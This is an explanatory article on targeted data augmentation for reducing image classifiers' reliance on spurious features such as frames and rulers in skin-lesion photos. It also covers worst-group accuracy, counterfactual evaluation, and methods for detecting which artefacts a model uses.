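# Targeted data augmentation for removing bias: choosing what to augment and measuring robustness

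## What is targeted augmentation, and how does it differ from ordinary augmentation?

Targeted data augmentation is a machine-learning technique for stopping a model from relying on a particular misleading cue. Suppose a hospital suspects that its skin-cancer classifier reacts to the ruler that doctors sometimes lay beside a mole. Its engineers can alter the training photographs, or add new ones, until rulers appear about equally often with harmless and cancerous moles, so that a ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

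Data augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples. Developers of image classifiers have used it since the 1990s, mostly because they had too few images. The usual alterations are flips, rotations, crops and colour changes, which are chosen without guessing what the model gets wrong. Targeted augmentation is newer and more specific, and it depends on guessing this correctly.

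*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) uses ISIC-2020, a public collection of 33,126 skin-lesion images, some of which contain rulers, dark frames, hair or pen marks. Earlier research had found that frames tend to accompany malignant lesions and ruler marks benign ones, though neither is a symptom. A spurious feature is one that, like these, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the model will be used. A spurious feature that is a concrete thing in the input, such as a ruler, is also an artefact.

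Telling a spurious feature from a genuine one is hard because both predict the label, and ordinary statistics has no concept that separates them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) use causality to separate them, asking whether the correct label would change if only that feature changed. A seagull moved from the beach to a car park is still a seagull, so the background is spurious. Which features are spurious also depends on the task. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out that for a model meant to recognise habitats, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one. They trace some spurious correlations to the world itself, since waterbirds do spend their time near water, and others to how the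 data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

### How a model comes to use the background

In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 500 show cows and 500 show camels. Each animal stands on grass or sand, and 95% of each animal's photographs have the expected background, so there are 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 475 camels on sand.

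Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model settings θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label.

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right without any knowledge of animals. A rule based on the animal could get all 1,000 right, so in principle it can reach a lower average loss. In practice, models often learn the background rule first, because grass and sand differ in colour over most of the picture, while humps and horns are harder to learn and sometimes out of sight. Steinmann and colleagues list both reasons, simplicity and noise in the relevant feature.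 They also give a more basic reason, which is that the labels specify the right answer without specifying why it is right.

Once the model has learned the background rule, the 950 pictures that fit it produce little loss and change the model's settings little. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions. The model could reduce it by learning what a camel looks like, but a large neural network can also memorise each of the 50 pictures from incidental details that won't recur. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reproduced this in a small simulation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They gave a linear classifier one core feature that always matched the label, one spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8 that the classifier could learn faster, and 1,200 features of pure noise. With standard training, the classifier used the spurious feature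 for the majority and the noise to memorise the exceptions, although the core feature alone would have been enough to classify every example correctly.

The same thing happens in real networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built Waterbirds, now a standard test, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Their standard network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on new pictures from its worst subgroup was only 60.0%. When they penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent memorising, the network misclassified many of the rare pictures instead, and accuracy on the worst subgroup fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing.

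These networks do learn about the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds-style data and then showed them birds against plain grey. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures to 93.7%. For a network whose training data contained no exceptions to the link between bird and background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. So the networks had the right features but gave the background too much weight in the final decision. However, they had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection. In synthetic tests without pretraining, the researchers recovered the true feature less well when it was complex and the simple cue matched the label every time.

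### Two scores for the same model

To measure the problem, Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into subgroups. A subgroup is a pair $g = (y, a)$, where *y* is the label and *a* is the value of some other attribute, here the background. Two labels and two backgrounds make four subgroups. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ for the share of new examples from subgroup *g* that model *f* gets right, and $\alpha_g = n_g/n$ for that subgroup's share of the training data. Then

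$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{in-dist}}(f) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, \mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

In-distribution accuracy is the usual average, on test data with the same proportions as the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the score on whichever subgroup the model handles worst. Suppose the cow-and-camel model performs like this:

| Subgroup (label, background) | Training images | Share of training data | Accuracy on new images |
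|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 475 | 47.5% | 96% |
| Cow, sand | 25 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Camel, grass | 25 | 2.5% | 60% |
| Camel, sand | 475 | 47.5% | 96% |

Its in-distribution accuracy is 0.475 × 96 + 0.025 × 40 + 0.025 × 60 + 0.475 × 96, or 93.7%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, which is worse than random guessing. A model with 90% accuracy in every subgroup would have 3.7 points lower in-distribution accuracy but 50 points higher worst-group accuracy. Which model is better depends on how often cows on sand will appear in use, which the training set may not reflect.

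The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured a standard Waterbirds model's accuracy on each subgroup and found 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The average was 97.3%. Their worst subgroup did better than Sagawa's 60.0% partly because they chose the training settings to suit it. Most research on spurious features since then has reported worst-group accuracy, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Change is Hard* that raising it can lower other useful measures, such as worst-case precision.

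### What flips and crops leave in place

Adding a mirror image of each of the 1,000 photographs, a generic augmentation, doesn't change how often the background matches the animal. A mirrored cow on grass is still a cow on grass, so the four subgroups double to 950, 50, 50 and 950, and the background still matches the animal 95% of the time. Random crops do no better. A tight crop sometimes removes the background altogether, but this happens equally often whether or not the background matches the animal, so the match rate is still 95% among the pictures where some background remains.

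With probability *p*, a targeted augmentation cuts the animal out of its picture and pastes it onto a background chosen by coin toss. The expected agreement between animal and background falls to 0.95 − 0.45*p*. This is 72.5% at *p* = 0.5 and 50% at *p* = 1, when the background no longer predicts the animal.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, gave this contrast a general form. They treat an input as built from four kinds of feature, $x = f(x_{\text{obj}}, x_{\text{noise}}, x_{\text{robust}}, x_{\text{spu}})$: the object itself, irrelevant variation such as which way it faces, features of the setting that remain informative everywhere, and features of the setting that are spurious. With a prime marking a fresh random draw, the two kinds of augmentation are

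$$A_{\text{generic}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x'_{\text{noise}},\, x_{\text{robust}},\, x_{\text{spu}})$$

$$A_{\text{targeted}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x_{\text{noise}},\, x_{\text{robust}},\, x'_{\text{spu}})$$

Flipping an image, an ordinary augmentation, changes a feature that was not causing the bias. Targeted augmentation changes the spurious feature and preserves everything else, including any useful information in the setting.

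Real generic augmentations don't fit the formula exactly. Heavy recolouring, for example, might make sand and grass harder to tell apart. That would be consistent with Gao and colleagues' account that crops and rotations have sometimes helped models in unfamiliar settings, though the gains are often small and inconsistent across datasets. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) tested the difference more directly in *Model Patching*. They trained an image generator to redraw each picture as a member of the other subgroups in its class. When they replaced the generator with the best generic augmentations of the time, the accuracy gap between subgroups widened by 3.35%.

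### Three ways to aim an augmentation

The simplest way to do targeted augmentation is to randomise the artefact. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues drew black frames and ruler marks onto skin-lesion images, and glasses onto faces in a gender-classification dataset. They added each artefact with a set probability, regardless of the image's label, and left the label unchanged. Adding an artefact is easier than removing one, because erasing hair or a reflection from a photograph tends to leave traces that the model can also learn. Random insertion also needs no subgroup label for each training image, but someone must have identified the artefact and have a convincing way to draw it.

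A counterfactual edit can instead change the content that determines the label and leave the rest alone. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. The word "thriller" now appears once with each label, so it predicts neither. In the photographs, the same kind of edit would swap the animal and keep the background. Editing one copy of each picture would add 475 camels on grass, 475 cows on sand, and 25 pictures to each of the common subgroups, bringing all four subgroups to 500. The editors don't have to know which features are spurious, because whatever they leave unchanged ends up paired with both labels. This method is therefore the least "targeted", but it may be the most useful when nobody knows which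 features to suspect.

The remaining approach is to create new examples of a rare subgroup while keeping the label. Goel and colleagues did this with CycleGANs, networks that learn to make pictures from one collection look like those from another without needing matched pairs. They trained one for each pair of subgroups within a class, so that a cow on grass could become the same cow on sand. They then trained the classifier on the originals and translations together, adding a penalty whenever its predictions differed between versions of the same picture. One translated copy of every photograph would again bring each subgroup to 500. However, this method requires subgroup labels on the training data, and the generator must learn from however few examples the rare subgroup contains.

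### Methods that add no new examples

Augmentation has several rivals that work only with the examples already in hand, and researchers regularly use them as comparisons.

Subgroup balancing makes the subgroups equally common in training. Idrissi and colleagues do this in two ways. One is to cut every subgroup down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 100 of the 1,000 pictures in the invented example. The other is to sample from the subgroups equally often, so that each picture of a cow on sand is drawn 19 times as often as each picture of a cow on grass. Both need a subgroup label for every training example.

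GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst subgroup:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

During training, it keeps shifting weight towards the subgroups that currently have the highest loss. It needs subgroup labels on all the training data. It also needs strong regularisation (limits on how closely the model can fit that data), because a network that has memorised the training data has no high-loss subgroup left to improve.

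JTT ("just train twice") avoids labelling the training set. Liu and colleagues train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model in which those examples count many times over. They expected the first model's mistakes to be mostly exceptions to the spurious rule, and on Waterbirds those mistakes included 87.5% of the rarest subgroup.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that standard training already produces good features. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, fitting the new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. Only that set needs subgroup labels.

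Even JTT depends on some subgroup labels to choose how long to train and how much extra weight to give the errors. Liu and colleagues made those choices using a small labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar dependence in every method they compared. Ordinary class labels can partly replace subgroup labels. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, stopped training their own two-stage method at the point where accuracy differed least between classes, and lost little or no worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues got surprisingly good results by picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

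## How is a known artefact neutralised by inserting it at random?

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) divide the method into four steps: identify the bias, design a way to insert it, train with random insertion, and evaluate the result. Their paper, *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, is the journal version of their 2023 preprint.

### Identifying the bias

The researchers looked for suspicious artefacts in their skin-lesion and face images, then counted them. They labelled 2,000 skin lesions by hand and added the labels already published in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022), for a total of 4,001 images. An artefact ratio is the share of a class's images that contain the artefact. The class ratio is one class's artefact ratio divided by the other's, and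 it is 1 when the artefact carries no information about the label.

| Artefact | Benign images | Malignant images | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5.20% | 26.05% | 5.01 |
| Ruler | 21.09% | 29.30% | 1.39 |
| Hair | 47.88% | 43.40% | 0.91 |

For the faces, a network trained to detect glasses labelled the whole training set. It found glasses on 11.19% of the men and 1.44% of the women, a class ratio of 7.79.

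Such counts depend on what qualifies as an artefact. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) included soft shadows and darkened corners as vignetting. They found vignetting in 9,187 (36%) of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, an earlier release of the same collection. That is more than the frame count in either class above.

The paper repeats the older claim that rulers accompany benign lesions and says its own labels support it, but in its table rulers are more common on malignant lesions. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, likewise found a weak positive correlation between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019.

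### Designing the insertion and training with it

The researchers inserted each type of artefact differently. For frames, they prepared six black round or rectangular masks for training, which they scaled and rotated at random, and kept five others for testing. For rulers, they used 411 segmentation masks, which mark the pixels a ruler occupies, to cut real rulers out of some photographs and paste them onto others, also scaled and rotated at random. They placed glasses, including sunglasses, a third of the way down the face and did not rotate them, so that the placement looked plausible. They used 30 pairs for training and eight for testing.

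They then trained three networks. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are convolutional networks, which interpret an image by combining small local patterns. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them all to one another. They trained each network for five passes through the data, with insertion probability *p* set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and did separate training runs for frames and rulers.

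According to the code's documentation, *Targeted Data Augmentations for Bias Mitigation* (AgaMiko, 2022), the program inserts frames as it loads each image, so the same lesion can appear with a frame in one pass and without one in the next. At *p* = 0.5, only about one image in 32 would have no frame added in any of five passes.

### What insertion does to the class ratio

Suppose a share *q* of a class already has frames. Insertion with probability *p* gives frames to a share *p* of the rest, so the new rate is

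$$q' = q + (1-q)\,p$$

At *p* = 0.5, the benign rate rises from 5.20% to 5.20 + 94.80 × 0.5, or 52.6%. The malignant rate rises from 26.05% to 26.05 + 73.95 × 0.5, or 63.0%. The ratio of the malignant rate to the benign rate falls from 5.01 to 1.20.

| *p* | Benign with frame | Malignant with frame | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.01 |
| 0.25 | 28.9% | 44.5% | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 63.0% | 1.20 |
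| 0.75 | 76.3% | 81.5% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The 2022 paper's training set has 26,033 benign and 4,085 malignant images, so 14% of all images are malignant. If the same frame rates hold there, about 44% of framed images are malignant. After frames are inserted at random with *p* = 0.5, that share falls to about 16%, so a frame gives the network almost no information about whether an image is malignant.

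The absence of a frame remains informative, however. The frame-free share of each class is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), and dividing the benign share by the malignant one cancels the second factor:

$$\frac{(1-0.0520)(1-p)}{(1-0.2605)(1-p)} = \frac{0.9480}{0.7395} \approx 1.28$$

A benign image is thus 1.28 times as likely as a malignant one to have no frame, for every *p* below 1. Raising *p* only reduces the number of frame-free images. At *p* = 1, the network trains only on images with frames, although most of the lesions it will classify in use have none.

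A clue of 1.28 is weaker than one of 5.01, but networks may well use an artefact's absence too. *Stay-Positive* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, describes training data in which some real photographs had traces of WEBP compression and the fakes had none. It hypothesises that a detector can learn to treat missing WEBP traces as a sign that an image is fake.

In principle, using different insertion rates for the two classes would remove the imbalance. Adding frames to 22% of the frame-free benign images and to no malignant ones would bring both classes to about 26%. But then every pasted frame would be on a benign lesion, and any visible trace of pasting would become a new spurious feature. Inserting frames without regard to the label avoids this but leaves the imbalance of 1.28.

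### Measuring the effect by inserting the artefact again

To evaluate the networks, the researchers used counterfactual bias insertion, which asks what a model would have predicted if the artefact had been there. They record the model's prediction for every test image, add the artefact to every test image, and count how many predictions change class:

$$\text{switched} = \sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_k) \neq \hat{y}(x_k^{\text{artefact}})\big]$$

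They repeat this for each test mask and average the counts, so the results contain fractions of an image. They also compute F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags), separately for the clean and altered images.

The measure comes from Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. Their classifier classified 31 of 884 benign lesions as malignant. After they added a black frame to each image, it classified 228 as malignant. The paper also suggested inserting artefacts at random during training as a remedy.

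It also included a control, a red circle that occurs nowhere in the data, so no network could have learned to associate it with a diagnosis. The circle moved the average prediction by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, a ruler by 1.2 to 2.2, and a frame by more than 30. The frame effect is therefore a learned bias, while the ruler effect is no larger than that of an arbitrary mark.

The 2025 study has no such control, which makes its ruler results hard to explain. When the researchers pasted a ruler onto images, between 79% and 97% of the predictions that changed went from malignant to benign, even though rulers are more common in images of malignant lesions. Perhaps the pasted ruler mainly covers or disturbs the features that made the lesion look malignant, in which case the test partly measures damage to the image.

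### The results

Without targeted augmentation, adding a frame changed an average of 1,928.8 of DenseNet's predictions, about a quarter of the test set. It changed 5,014.2 of the transformer's, or two-thirds, all from benign to malignant. The table gives each network's lowest number of changed predictions with targeted augmentation, and its clean F1 at that setting.

| Artefact | Network | Switched, untreated | Fewest switched, treated | Clean F1, untreated | Clean F1, treated |
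|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet | 1,928.8 | 49.8 (*p* = 0.5) | 88.18% | 88.22% |
| Frame | EfficientNet | 504.2 | 187.0 (*p* = 0.25) | 86.56% | 83.23% |
| Frame | Transformer | 5,014.2 | 87.2 (*p* = 1) | 88.85% | 90.30% |
| Ruler | DenseNet | 142.4 | 77.2 (*p* = 0.25) | 89.62% | 89.84% |
| Ruler | EfficientNet | 173.4 | 93.0 (*p* = 1) | 87.89% | 88.56% |
| Ruler | Transformer | 189.4 | 33.6 (*p* = 1) | 88.85% | 78.76% |
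| Glasses | DenseNet | 908.4 | 235.6 (*p* = 0.25) | 96.90% | 96.95% |
| Glasses | EfficientNet | 800.9 | 237.4 (*p* = 0.75) | 96.41% | 96.66% |
| Glasses | Transformer | 262.1 | 144.6 (*p* = 1) | 97.69% | 97.34% |

The reductions for frames, 39-fold for DenseNet and 57-fold for the transformer, are too large to be due to chance. But they come from the best of several settings, which were compared on the same test images used for the reported results, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

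The transformer had a higher clean F1 than the untreated EfficientNet but was ten times as susceptible to an added frame, so ordinary scores did not reveal this weakness. The authors suspect that attending to the whole image makes the transformer vulnerable to artefacts around the lesion. They did not test this explanation, and the transformer was the network least affected by glasses.

Some of the susceptibility to frames that targeted augmentation removed from EfficientNet in 2025 may have come from short training. In the 2022 paper, Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained the same architecture without targeted augmentation, for up to 20 passes through the training data instead of five. Adding frames changed only 129 of its predictions on 7,530 test images, fewer than for the best treated EfficientNet in 2025, and its F1 on clean images was higher, at 91.99%. However, the two experiments may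 have used different frames, and the number of changed predictions varied widely from one frame to another, with thin frames mostly pushing predictions towards benign and large ones towards malignant.

### Is the cost negligible?

The authors report "only a negligible increase in the error rate". For DenseNet on skin lesions this holds, since its clean F1 never falls by more than about one point. Two of the other series contradict it:

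| *p* | EfficientNet, clean | EfficientNet, frame added | Transformer, clean | Transformer, ruler added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.56% | 73.81% | 88.85% | 87.47% |
| 0.25 | 83.23% | 78.61% | 79.87% | 78.99% |
| 0.5 | 79.06% | 73.22% | 80.30% | 80.22% |
| 0.75 | 78.12% | 78.00% | 78.94% | 76.82% |
| 1 | 73.02% | 72.90% | 78.76% | 78.54% |

EfficientNet loses 13.5 points of clean F1 with frames at *p* = 1. The transformer loses 10.1 points with rulers at *p* = 1 and 9.0 at *p* = 0.25.

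Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain drops of 10 and 13 points. The study reports no repeated runs, but it lists two clean scores for the untreated DenseNet, 88.18% beside the frame results and 89.62% beside the ruler results, and two for EfficientNet that differ by a similar amount. If these come from separate runs, differences of a point or so mean little, but the drops are much larger than that.

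These two series also show a weakness in the measure itself. The gap between EfficientNet's clean and framed scores shrinks from 12.76 points to 0.12 because the clean score fell. At *p* = 1, the score on framed images is slightly lower than before treatment. The transformer is a worse case. Pasted rulers lowered the untreated network's score by only 1.38 points, so there was little to repair, and every treated version did worse than the untreated one on images with rulers. A network that gives the same wrong answer with and without a ruler has a perfect switching score, so the count is informative only alongside the F1 on altered images. Deciding how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness requires other measures too.

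Part of the drop in clean F1 may be harmless. The clean test images come from the same collection as the training images, so frames still help to predict malignancy there, and a network that stops using them loses some correct predictions. That can't be the main reason for EfficientNet's drop, because DenseNet and the transformer also learned to ignore frames at *p* = 1 and lost less than a point combined.

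### Choosing *p*

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues recommend a value of *p* around 0.5. They argue that training then includes enough images with the artefact for the network to learn to ignore it, and enough unaltered images for it to handle those well. This fits the arithmetic, since most of the imbalance has gone by *p* = 0.5 and no frame-free images remain at *p* = 1.

Their results are less orderly. Of the nine combinations of network and artefact, four had the fewest switched predictions at *p* = 1, three at 0.25, and one each at 0.5 and 0.75. EfficientNet with frames had 310 switches at 0.5, more than at 0.25 or 1. The transformer's switches with rulers rose from 189.4 to 290 at *p* = 0.75, although the authors also write that every *p* above zero reduced switching. (For frames, the transformer's published row at *p* = 0.25 largely duplicates EfficientNet's, so the result for one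 setting is unknown.) With results this irregular, *p* is better tuned for each network and artefact, on validation images with and without the artefact.

### Pasted artefacts and real ones

The researchers kept the training and test masks apart, so the networks had not seen the frames used to test them. But according to AgaMiko's documentation, the evaluation uses the same functions to insert artefacts as the training did. The study therefore measures resistance to pasted artefacts.

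The class-ratio calculation above assumes that a network can't distinguish a pasted frame from a real one. If it can, perhaps by an unnaturally sharp edge, it can learn to ignore pasted frames while still treating real ones as a sign of cancer, and switching counts would fall just as they did. The study doesn't report accuracy for benign lesions with real frames, the subgroup the bias should harm most. It also compares the treated networks only with untreated ones, not with reweighting or any other remedy.

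Bissoto and colleagues tested networks on real artefacts instead of pasted ones. They sorted existing photographs into "trap sets", in which dark corners and rulers accompany melanoma in training and benign lesions in testing, so a network that relies on the artefacts fails badly. Standard training scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. Their best method, which combined GroupDRO with blanking out the skin around the lesion at test time, reached 0.74. Nobody appears to have tested random insertion this way.

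The authors themselves list fewer limits. They acknowledge that someone has to identify the bias by hand, and they leave automatic identification, handling several artefacts at once, and other kinds of data such as text to future work. An early poster by Mikołajczyk and Grochowski, *Mitigating bias with Targeted Data Augmentations*, adds that the masks were unevenly spread across types of hair and ruler, which may have affected how well the method worked on each.

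*DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, October 2026) provides expert-reviewed labels for seven artefacts, including dark corners and rulers, on 20,211 public skin images. Researchers could use these labels to test whether a network trained on pasted frames correctly classifies benign lesions with real dark corners more often than a network trained without them.

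## How can one find which artefacts a model relies on?

Inserting frames at random helps only if someone already suspects that the model relies on frames. To identify such an artefact, one has to check whether it correlates with the label and then, separately, whether the model uses it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues counted frames and rulers in each class, which can show only correlation. Steinmann and colleagues call a spurious correlation in the data a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it.

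A model can ignore a feature that correlates strongly with the label, so augmentation is needed only for features that there is evidence the model uses. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added features, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. All three networks that Alavi checked used the same six features, but only one clearly used a faint grating pattern. Augmenting against the grating would have removed little bias from the other two.

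### Clustering heat maps

A heat map shows how much each part of an image contributed to one prediction. Inspecting heat maps one by one can't establish that a model consistently avoids an artefact. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed a method for sorting them in bulk, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

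SpRAy makes a heat map for every image in a class by tracing the network's output back, layer by layer, to the pixels. It shrinks each map to a coarse grid, measures how similar every pair of maps is, and links similar maps in a graph. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Finally, a person works out what the heat maps in each group have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes this last step easier by plotting the maps in two dimensions, where unusual groups stand out.

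*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a simple example with images of handwritten zeros, half red and half white. The heat maps formed two groups, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

SpRAy sorts the model's behaviour rather than the images themselves, so a group of this kind is some evidence that the model uses the artefact. However, a heat map shows only which part of an image the model relied on, not which feature of that part. A group of maps that highlight the edges of skin photographs would clearly point to frames, but a group that highlights faces could mean hair, skin tone, age or gender.

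### Using a helper model's training history

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAB, a method that looks for training examples that reveal a bias, rather than pixels that do. TAB trains a helper model in the standard way and records the loss on every training example after each pass through the data. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, the loss on those images soon falls, but the loss on a cow on sand stays high until the network memorises the image. Within each class, TAB sorts these loss histories into two clusters and assumes that the smaller one contains the examples that go against the bias. It then copies examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new model from scratch.

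JTT also uses a first model's mistakes, but only those made at one chosen point in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the share of exceptions caught this way falls quickly as training continues, at a speed that varies between datasets. Using the whole training history avoids having to choose a point, so subgroup labels aren't needed to make that choice.

The clusters included only 41% of the exceptions on Waterbirds and 41% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the exceptions are blond men. On two sets of coloured digits, they included 66% and 29%. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA.

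The paper also reports that 66% of the Waterbirds training set went against the bias after copying. That can't be right as stated, since the smaller clusters and their copies make up only half of the new set. The figure may describe the smaller clusters alone. The equivalent figure for CelebA is 9%, so whichever set the figure describes, most of the images TAB copied there were not blond men.

TAB stands for "Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation", but its basic form only repeats existing examples, which makes it a kind of reweighting. It also doesn't identify what the bias is, so somebody still has to look through the smaller cluster to find out. That cluster may include mislabelled and blurred pictures, since these are also slow to learn.

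### Tracing errors back to training examples

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, start from a subgroup's errors and ask which training examples caused them. They use a datamodel, which predicts how a network's output on one picture *z* depends on the set *D* of examples it was trained on:

$$\hat{f}_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i$$

The output here is the network's confidence in the correct answer, expressed as log-odds. The coefficient $\tau(z)_i$ is the contribution of training example *i*, and a negative value means training on it makes the network worse on *z*. Measuring these coefficients directly would require retraining the network many times, so D3M estimates them from gradients and averages the estimates over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.

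D3M then averages the coefficients within each subgroup *g* of a small labelled validation set, and combines the subgroups with more weight on those that have a high loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Jain and colleagues deleted the training examples with negative scores and retrained the model. They tested this on a version of CelebA where the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and where young women and old men are over-represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. This required removing roughly 10,000 examples, whereas balancing the subgroups would have required removing 30,000.

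The worst-scoring examples included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many had labelling errors, such as platinum-blond hair recorded as grey. When wrong labels cause a bias, correcting or deleting them makes more sense than augmentation, which would copy the errors.

A variant, Auto-D3M, needs no subgroup labels. It assumes that a hidden subgroup depends on different training examples from the rest of its class. For each class, it finds the direction in which the coefficients vary most between validation pictures (the first principal component) and splits the pictures along it. On ImageNet, this separated pictures of tench (a fish) with people from those without. It also split cauliflowers by colour, into raw and cooked ones. A person had to look at the pictures to name these differences. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the researchers also chose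 by eye the direction that captured negation, so the procedure was not fully automatic there.

### Comparing mistakes with confident successes in words

Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, is also meant to name the bias. For each class, it collects two groups: up to 200 held-out examples that the model gets wrong or only just gets right, and the 500 training examples that the model gets right by the largest margin. The margin is the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its score for the alternative. On Waterbirds, 93% of the landbirds in the first group were pictured over water, compared with none of those in the second.

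A model that reads both images and text then writes a one-sentence caption for every picture, covering the main object, the background and any visible writing. The nouns and adjectives that appear in at least five captions form a list of 220 to 325 concepts. Another model, CLIP, scores how well every picture matches each concept.

MD-PEEL then tests each concept statistically by comparing the average rating of the confident pictures with that of the troublesome ones. It shuffles the pictures between the two sets 100,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large, and applies a stricter threshold to account for the number of concepts. A language model combines the concepts that pass this test with its own reading of the captions to produce up to eight hypotheses per class, such as "waterfront scenes". It discards any that describe the object itself.

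So far, this shows only that a concept correlates with the model's mistakes. To test whether the model uses the suspected feature, MD-PEEL removes it from 100 confident pictures and adds it to 100 troublesome ones (or the reverse, depending on where the feature was more common), then measures how far the margin moves. On Waterbirds, swapping the background lowered the margin of confident landbird pictures by 9.9 on average and raised that of troublesome ones by 9.1. Slightly changing the brightness moved the margin by less than 0.1 in both groups, while blurring lowered it by 3.0 and 2.2 respectively.

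MD-PEEL identified the background as an artefact on Waterbirds. On UrbanCars, which places cars in city or country scenes beside a second object, such as an animal, it identified both the scene and the object. On CelebA, it identified gender in only one run of three, and only through the hypothesis "beard". The hypothesis "feature a man" had passed the trial edit in that run, but an automatic audit rejected it because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person.

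The Waterbirds and UrbanCars results are less impressive than they sound, because the language model matched each hypothesis to a short list of exact edits that already contained the right answers. On sentence pairs, where the known biases are negation and word overlap, MD-PEEL confirmed neither in any run. It never proposed word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences and so doesn't show up in descriptions of either one.

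### Why the trial edit needs a placebo

Alavi first compared each trial edit with small changes in brightness and sharpness, but these turned out to be too weak a comparison. MD-PEEL picks the confident pictures for their extremely high margins and the troublesome ones for their extremely low margins, so almost any large edit tends to lower the high margins and raise the low ones. Replacing most of a picture may change its margin even if the model doesn't rely on the kind of background.

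A placebo edit performs the same operation as the real edit but keeps the suspected feature. For example, it replaces one water scene with another, or moves a watermark instead of deleting it. If the margin changes as much as it did in the real edit, the suspected feature was not the reason for the change.

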